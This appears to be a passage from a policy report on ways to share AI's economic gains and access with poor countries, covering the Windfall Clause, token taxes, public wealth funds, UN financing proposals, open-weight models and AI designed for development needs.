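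Dependence of this kind isn't entirely new, because foreign suppliers could always refuse to sell spare parts or equipment. But a phone network would run for years after such a refusal, while a hosted model stops working as soon as the supplier cuts off access. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are an exception, because a company or ministry that has a copy can keep using it whatever the developer decides. It will still need chips to run the model, and newer versions may not be open. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that developers release openly has been falling since 2020.

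## Proposals to share the money from AI

A country with no AI companies and few AI users gets little of AI's gains through the market. Researchers, politicians and AI companies have proposed ways to share some of the money, through pledges of future profits, taxes on AI use, and funds that hold shares. The plans with a realistic source of money would mostly benefit Americans or have no defined beneficiaries yet. Those meant for the whole world depend on companies or governments that have not agreed to pay.

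### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any AI windfall, meaning profits so large that a company could earn them only through a breakthrough that transformed the economy. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, while the promise still cost them little.

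The amount owed rises in steps, like an income tax, but the brackets are shares of world output:

| Company's yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The small payments in the second bracket would test the system and show that the company meant to keep its word. In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to benefit humanity broadly, but left who would distribute it, and to whom, for later research.

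They also argued that American company law allows such a promise, because courts judge managers by what they knew when they decided. If a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning that $5 trillion a year, the expected cost of signing was about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

By the same reasoning, the pledge becomes harder to sign as AI improves. If the chance of a windfall rises to 10 percent, the expected cost rises to $6.5 billion, and a shorter wait for the windfall would raise it further.

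No leading AI company is known to have adopted the Windfall Clause. OpenAI had a related rule. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It abolished the cap in October 2025, before it had made any profit to share, and instead gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the company's shares. At the $850 billion valuation reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), that stake would be worth about $220 billion. But the nonprofit lost its claim to nearly everything above the cap, the part of the promise that resembled the clause.

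### What a profit pledge would pay

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and 800 million people live in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day. Both figures are close to recent estimates. Suppose also that one company signs the Windfall Clause, and everything it owes goes to these people in equal payments, with no overheads.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit | Amount owed | Payment per person in extreme poverty |
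|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $240 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.50 |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $13.50 |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion | $314 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $970.8 billion | $1,214 |

In the third row, the company owes nothing on its first $120 billion, 1 percent of the next $1,080 billion and 20 percent of the remaining $1,200 billion. A payment of $314 a year is about 86 cents a day, which would matter a great deal to someone living on less than $3 a day. But only a handful of companies have ever earned $120 billion in a year.

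The amount owed also depends on how many companies share the profits. If three companies each earn profits equal to 0.9 percent of world output, they would owe $28.8 billion in total, or $36 per person. A single company with the same total profit would owe $419 billion, or $524 per person. The contract would therefore have to count a company's subsidiaries together, or a company could escape the higher rate by splitting itself up.

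The share of AI's gain that a pledge could redistribute depends on how much suppliers keep. Nordhaus estimated that suppliers of past innovations kept 2.2 percent of the gain. If AI is worth $10 trillion a year and a single supplier keeps that share, it earns $220 billion and owes $1 billion under the clause, or 0.01 percent of the gain. If it keeps 30 percent, it earns $3 trillion and owes $371 billion, or 3.7 percent. The clause is best understood as insurance against unusually concentrated profits. Even if the supplier kept 30 percent, users would keep $7 trillion, so a country whose people can't use AI would still miss most of the gain.

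The steep fall in the price of older AI models suggests that users will get most of the benefit. Investors expect large profits, but apparently not a windfall on this scale. Zawya reports that a 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. At 25 times yearly profit, a fairly ordinary multiple for a large company, that valuation implies a yearly profit of about $39 billion, a third of the clause's lowest threshold. A company earning $2.4 trillion a year would be worth $60 trillion at the same multiple. Investors could be wrong, and a pledge is easiest to obtain while they think a windfall is unlikely.

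### Taxing AI where people use it

A government can tax the use of AI without waiting for a windfall or a company's consent. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a "token tax" in *Position*, a surcharge on what AI companies charge for tokens (word fragments). Under a 10 percent tax, a company that bills a customer in Argentina $1 would owe the Argentine government 10 cents, wherever the company and its servers are. Only companies above a set revenue would pay. Sales to other businesses would be exempt, to avoid discouraging investment in AI.

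The AI company could cheat by underreporting tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the count, using its own records and tests that don't require access to the model's inner workings. If that failed, it would apply a standard charge based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do the first two steps reliably. A tax introduced now would therefore need the outside audit, which is the hardest of the three to write into law because it exposes trade secrets.

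There are other gaps. Google runs its own models on its own cloud, so it would be checking itself. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments might have to keep an international register of advanced chips to find such firms.

They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation, because a company that made its model twice as efficient would halve its computation tax but still owe tax on the same number of tokens. But their proposed tax is a percentage of the bill, so it also shrinks when prices fall. When the price of a model like the first ChatGPT's fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, a 10 percent tax would have dropped from $2 to less than a cent. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would cause the largest percentage price increases for cheap models, which people in poor countries are most likely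 to use.

Countries that use AI without producing it could collect a token tax themselves instead of waiting for a donor. But the tax would raise very little in the poorest ones. A country of 50 million people would have 100,000 chatbot users if 0.2 percent of people used one, roughly the share the World Bank found for ChatGPT in low-income countries in 2025. Even if all of them paid $20 a month, a 10 percent tax would raise $2.4 million a year, or about 5 cents per resident. Many would be using free versions, which produce no bill to tax.

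Irwin and colleagues warn that companies may pass the cost of the tax on to users and price out people who can barely afford AI. They suggest starting the tax only once AI is producing transformative growth or profits, but this would also delay the revenue.

Digital services taxes, which also fall on sales to local users, show how the United States might respond. Canada and India both gave up theirs when they faced American pressure alone. Irwin and colleagues accept that the United States could threaten tariffs, but argue that countries acting together would be harder to stop. They point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. That is a reasonable answer for Europe, which has a large market to bargain with. African countries would probably need to join a European scheme or act as a bloc to avoid backing down as Canada and India did.

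### International funds

A fund that owns shares receives dividends even if profits never reach a windfall. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe a proposed "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. They also mention a global fund run by many governments. They note that money is the most flexible thing to share because recipients can decide how to use it, but that it gives them no say over how companies develop AI.

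Someone would have to pay for the shares. A fund that bought $500 billion of them and received a 2 percent dividend would have $10 billion a year to distribute, or $12.50 for each person in extreme poverty. Governments willing to spend $500 billion could do more good sooner by giving the money directly, unless the shares rose a great deal. The case for buying shares, like the case for the Windfall Clause, is therefore strongest if AI makes its owners extremely rich.

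The World Inequality Lab, a research group in Paris, has a far larger plan that is not specific to AI. Its *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Global Justice Fund that would operate until 2100, alongside global taxes on income and on the wealth of millionaires and billionaires. Countries would receive dividends to move towards equal access to education and health. A World Sovereign Fund would shift the balance between private and public wealth. By 2100, average income would reach €5,000 a month in every country, closing a gap that is now 16-fold, and the poorer half of humanity would own 30 percent of the world's wealth, up from 2 percent.

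With a general wealth tax, nobody has to decide which profits come from AI. If AI made a few shareholders much richer, they would pay the tax whether they owned a chip maker, a model developer or a bank that used AI well. The tax would also raise money if AI turned out to be a disappointment. But no world government exists to collect it, and wealthy people could move much of their money to countries outside the system.

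### National funds and Anthropic's shares

In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a public fund through a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). Companies would hand over shares rather than cash, and those that reached the threshold later would also owe the tax (Newsday). The president would choose seven commissioners, subject to Senate approval, to run the fund and vote its shares against company decisions they considered harmful.

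Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay a 5 percent dividend, enough to give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Large technology companies usually pay out far less than 5 percent of their value, so the fund might have to press them for bigger dividends or sell shares.

The same $350 billion a year would give each person in extreme poverty about $440, but the bill gives them nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Sanders's argument that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly argues for sharing profits because companies train their models on material that people have produced over centuries. If producing that material entitles people to a share of the profits, many of those people are not American.

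OpenAI has also proposed a national fund, one of the policy ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). As quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, a "Public Wealth Fund" would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The fund would hold a mix of AI companies and other businesses. The Decoder reports that the document is mostly about the United States, though it says that solutions "must ultimately be global". OpenAI has not settled who would pay for the fund.

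In June 2026 President Trump was planning to talk to AI companies about public stakes, but Stan found no legal mechanism for giving Americans such shares. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Zuckerman (2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*) suspects that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owns part of a company has more reason to protect it. That could hurt foreign competitors and customers, who would also get no dividend.

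Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Its board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase would allow five additions, bringing the total to 15 percent. With earlier pledges by employees and founders, about 20 percent of the company's shares are meant for the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

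Anthropic says that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, such as workers affected by AI. It has not settled whether people outside the United States will benefit. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would receive support or oversee the fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, but the form also leaves outsiders with little power to hold Anthropic to any particular use of the money.

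At the $965 billion valuation, the 5 percent stake would be worth about $48 billion. If the fund spent a twentieth of that each year and sent all of it to people in extreme poverty, each person would get about $3 a year.

### How earlier promises fared

Rich countries have promised transfers to poor ones for decades. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on them to raise their aid to 0.7 percent of national income by the middle of the decade. Sweden and the Netherlands met the target on time, and a few others did later, but donors as a group have never come close. The United States never accepted the target. In 2024 members of the OECD's donor committee gave $212 billion, or 0.33 percent of their combined national income, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached 0.7 percent.

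Britain reached the aid target in 2013 and made it a legal duty in 2015, but if the government missed it, a minister only had to explain why to Parliament. Despite the law, the government cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021 and later announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027. Still, the $212 billion that donors gave while only half meeting the target is far more than the Windfall Clause would raise from a company earning 1 percent of world output.

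The seabed is a closer parallel, because governments agreed to share the profits before anyone had earned them. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, urged governments to treat the minerals of the deep ocean floor as the common heritage of mankind. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, created an International Seabed Authority to license mining in international waters and share the proceeds. The Authority was also to have its own mining company, and private miners would have to sell that company their technology.

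The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. A new agreement in 1994 removed the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production and rich countries' duty to finance the Authority's mining company. Britain and Germany then joined, but the United States did not. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, bypassing the Authority.

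By then nobody had begun commercial mining in international waters, so poor countries had received no royalties. This was mainly because mining had not been worth the cost, which was not the agreement's fault. But the agreement's history is evidence against the hope that countries will accept generous terms because the profits are still uncertain. The countries with the best mining companies saw early what they might lose, and the others weakened the terms to persuade them to join. Amount A failed in a similar way, since it could not take effect without the country where most of the affected companies were based.

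Supporters of the Windfall Clause point out that it needs no treaty. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that persuading a few companies is easier than winning over political majorities, and that a company can send money abroad more easily than a government can. They would accept taxes instead if governments introduced them, and suggest reducing what a company owes under the clause if the combined burden of the clause and taxes became too heavy.

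A signed contract would also be easier to enforce than a UN target, if it named someone with the right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting and monitoring could prevent much evasion, but admit that the clause alone probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks it. A company earning 2 percent of world output could spend an unusual amount on lawyers and lobbying.

Chancel and colleagues argue that their plan could win political support because most people would gain from it, even in rich countries, and that a coalition could begin without the United States or China. Clare and colleagues suggest that a leading AI state might share the benefits out of self-interest, either to win allies or to get other countries to agree to safety standards. The donors who paid for the Green Revolution had such motives, and they kept paying for decades. However, a profit-sharing scheme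 would require far more money than their small contributions, and it would let others decide how to spend it, whereas those donors could choose what to fund.

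## Proposals to share access to AI and to build it for poor countries' needs

Besides money, leading AI companies and countries could share access to finished AI systems and the resources for building them, such as computing power, data and trained engineers. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper by Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, describes both. By late 2026 governments had signed many declarations about sharing AI but had put little money behind them. Companies had done more, by letting anyone download some of their models. Some researchers also want AI built for the problems of poor countries, as breeders once developed crops for those countries' needs.

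### What each side wants

Aid donors and developing countries hope that AI will speed up growth and improve services such as health care. Many developing countries also want what Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination, the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology on their own terms. The leading AI states also hope to win customers and allies.

A US-led partnership pledged $100 million in 2024 to widen access to AI in developing countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of American AI in complete packages, from chips to applications. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries.

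This kind of rivalry can sustain funding, but it can also undermine recipient countries' self-determination. A donor might require a recipient to use only cloud services from the donor's own companies, or to give up building competing models.

### Shared computing power and the money for it

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) estimates that $1 billion to $3 billion could bring a group of countries with almost no AI capacity up to a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models within two to four years. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

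All contributions would be voluntary. Large technology companies might donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. To raise $1 billion, they would need $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. The UN cites an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and other countries made that charge compulsory, while technology companies could stop donating at any time.

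Another option is to issue bonds like those that help pay for vaccines. Donor governments make binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi spends the proceeds right away. The bonds make the pledged money available sooner but don't add to it. They suit vaccines better than AI chips, because vaccines can protect children for many years, while the chips would be out of date long before the donors finished paying.

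A creditor could also cancel a country's debt on condition that its government spends the same amount on AI. This frees money only if the government would otherwise have repaid the debt.

Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion in February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi (Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026)). That is about 0.4 percent of what five American technology companies were expected to invest this year, so it could help countries adapt AI but not build the most advanced models. No donor is known to have made a large contribution, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

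The New Delhi summit produced a declaration that 92 countries had signed by March, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). The declaration takes note of a charter on access to basic AI resources and a platform for copying successful uses of AI, but has no budget for either. AI companies separately committed to provide information on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. Better tests would be useful because models perform much worse in many languages with little written material, as the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* explains.

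In November, participants at another summit, held in Barbados, called for regional pools of the chips that run AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no funding figures. Pooling makes economic sense. If ten universities each need 100 chips for five weeks a year, they can take turns using one set of 100 instead of buying 1,000.

In 2024 India's government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for AI, including a national pool of subsidised chips for researchers and start-ups. That is less than a dollar per Indian. At the same rate per person, a country of 20 million people would have about $17 million, so small countries would do better to share a pool.

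The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February, and by October they were trying to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). It will start in five countries, but its backers still have to raise money (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). African leaders also resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund. The United Nations warned that several announcements of AI funds did not make clear where the money would come from.

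| Scheme | What it offers | Money by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India's national programme | Chips, data and training within India | About $1.25 billion approved |
| British, Canadian, American and Gates Foundation programme | AI projects in Africa | About $100 million promised in 2023 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Investment in African AI | Still raising money |
| UN Global Fund for AI | A basic level of AI capacity | $3 billion target, no large contribution known |
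| New Delhi declaration | Voluntary cooperation | No budget of its own |
| Barbados call to action | Regional pools of chips | No sums reported |

Free computing power alone may help a university as little as an electricity connection helped Kenyan households that could not afford appliances, because the university still needs engineers and data. However, if one university does not use its share of a computing pool, another can, whereas an idle power line cannot be moved to a village that would use it more.

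### Cheaper access to companies' own models

In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was at least 20 percent of average income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise access, or AI companies could charge less in poorer places, as Netflix and Microsoft do. OpenAI began doing something similar in August 2025 with a more limited plan in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month. Companies can't cut prices too far in one country, because customers elsewhere can disguise their location to get the discount.

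Mobile phones are an encouraging precedent. They spread quickly where companies could enter the market freely and customers could start with a small payment. Several AI companies now compete for users, and people can often start for free.

But phone operators could profit from customers who spent very little, so they had a lasting reason to serve them. Some AI companies have been running at a loss and may restrict their free versions once they need to make money. People also have to pay for a smartphone and data to use a free chatbot, and these costs are the main obstacles for those who are still offline.

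### Open-weight models and free seed

Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to the free seed of the Green Revolution. A government or company anywhere can download one and train it further on local material. By late 2026, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had released most of the best ones. In Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a UN scientific panel recommends combining open models with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. This can produce a useful language model at modest cost.

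Running a model costs money even when downloading it is free. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, running the model all year costs about $285,000. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs only about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, though it is much less capable.

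Free seed helped most where national breeders could cross it with local plants and farmers had water. Open-weight models similarly need local engineers, data and reliable power, but engineers are hard to keep. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

The comparison with seed fails in two ways. Public institutions bred the crops for poor countries, while AI companies release models for their own commercial reasons and can stop at any time. Farmers could also grow more seed from their last harvest, whereas a country that downloads a model still has to get the computing power to run it from somewhere else.

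### The case for AI designed for poor countries

In a commentary for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that today's AI suits rich countries, where expensive labour and cheap capital give companies a reason to automate work. Most developing countries have plenty of workers and little capital.

Suppose an AI system costs $400 a month and does the work of one clerk. An employer saves $2,600 a month in a rich country where clerks earn $3,000, but loses $200 in a poor country where they earn $200. Suppose another system makes nurses 30 percent more productive, and nurses earn the same as clerks in each country. That system is worth $900 a month per nurse in the rich country and $60 in the poor one. A company would therefore design either system for the rich country.

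The argument about capital is weaker for AI that customers rent, because they don't have to buy any machinery. If the clerical system's price fell to $40, employers in the poor country would also profit from using it, and clerks there would lose their jobs. Acemoglu is more persuasive about which problems companies choose to work on, since a company has little reason to work on farming advice for people who can hardly pay for it.

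He calls for a "Green Revolution for AI", in which developing countries would set the goals and international organisations would help with funding. He says that most of the intellectual leadership of the original Green Revolution came from developing countries, and credits the rice variety IR8 to two Indian scientists. But one of them, Gurdev Khush, joined the rice institute in 1967, after IR8 was released, and two Americans, Peter Jennings and Henry Beachell, did much of the breeding. National programmes were essential, but they worked with foreign scientists and donors who stayed involved for decades.

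Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI at UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab, makes a related case for "pro-development AI". This is AI that starts from a specific problem in a poorer country, usually has a narrow purpose, and comes from people who know the problem first-hand. Her example is low productivity in small services and informal businesses, where many people in poor countries work. Chatbots designed for office workers may do little to raise productivity there.

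She thinks this effort would be necessary even if AI could do almost any task. A system that is good at discovering drugs would not automatically be used on diseases of the poor, because drug companies have long neglected these diseases for lack of profit. This is a strong argument for paying for particular uses of AI, but a weaker one for building separate models, since general models improve so fast that a specialised one may soon be out of date.

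Klinova also wants new tests that measure progress on development problems, which could stay useful for longer than any model. A test of medical advice in Hausa, for instance, would help a Nigerian hospital choose between suppliers and show foreign companies what to improve. The UN panel similarly considers data the most reusable investment, and the one that currently gets the least money.

The World Bank mainly advises developing countries to adapt AI to local conditions, but suggests adopting existing tools first. It favours "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages or voice calls on basic phones. It also wants governments to use their buying power to test such tools and expand the ones that work in schools, clinics and farming.

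Crop research supports the emphasis on adapting, since African farmers rejected most of the varieties bred for other continents. Starting with adoption is less risky for AI, because a teacher can try a tool for a week and drop it, whereas a farmer who tries the wrong variety can lose a year's harvest. But AI's failures can be harder to notice than a failed crop, since a patient may not recognize bad medical advice. The World Bank's suggestion to begin with voluntary industry standards therefore seems optimistic for countries that can't yet test the tools themselves.

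### Security and dependence

Criminals and hostile governments could also use widely shared AI, for instance to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons. Poor countries might suffer most because they have the least capacity to respond. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, it can't recall them.

Dennis and colleagues describe several safeguards. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and limit how far outsiders can change it. Cloud companies could check that nobody uses subsidised chips to train a dangerous model. Engineers might also build controls into future chips, although this needs much more research.

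Leading states could offer access to AI to countries that accept safety rules, as the United States did with nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines sharing with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. In the nuclear case, however, India used a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes, to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

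The danger is much smaller for most of the tools that Klinova and the World Bank have in mind, because a system that forecasts rain or teaches fractions is of little use to a terrorist. It would therefore make sense to share these tools freely and keep the strictest controls for the most powerful general models.

Those controls have a drawback for the countries that receive AI, because a supplier that can block dangerous uses can also block legitimate ones. A country can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, but criminals can keep copies too.

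Sharing could also give poorer countries access to AI without control over it. In July 2026 the UN panel warned that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they rely on (The Next Web, 2026). A country that uses a Chinese model on an American company's cloud still depends on China for new versions and on the United States for computing power.

The World Bank proposes designing public systems so that they can switch between suppliers. This costs extra, and governments with small budgets may be tempted to skip it. A cheaper precaution is to keep a downloaded model in reserve, even if it is less capable than the one used daily. Depending on a supplier is still usually better than having no AI. A clinic that loses its AI adviser is no worse off than before it had one, unless the government has cut nurse training in the meantime.
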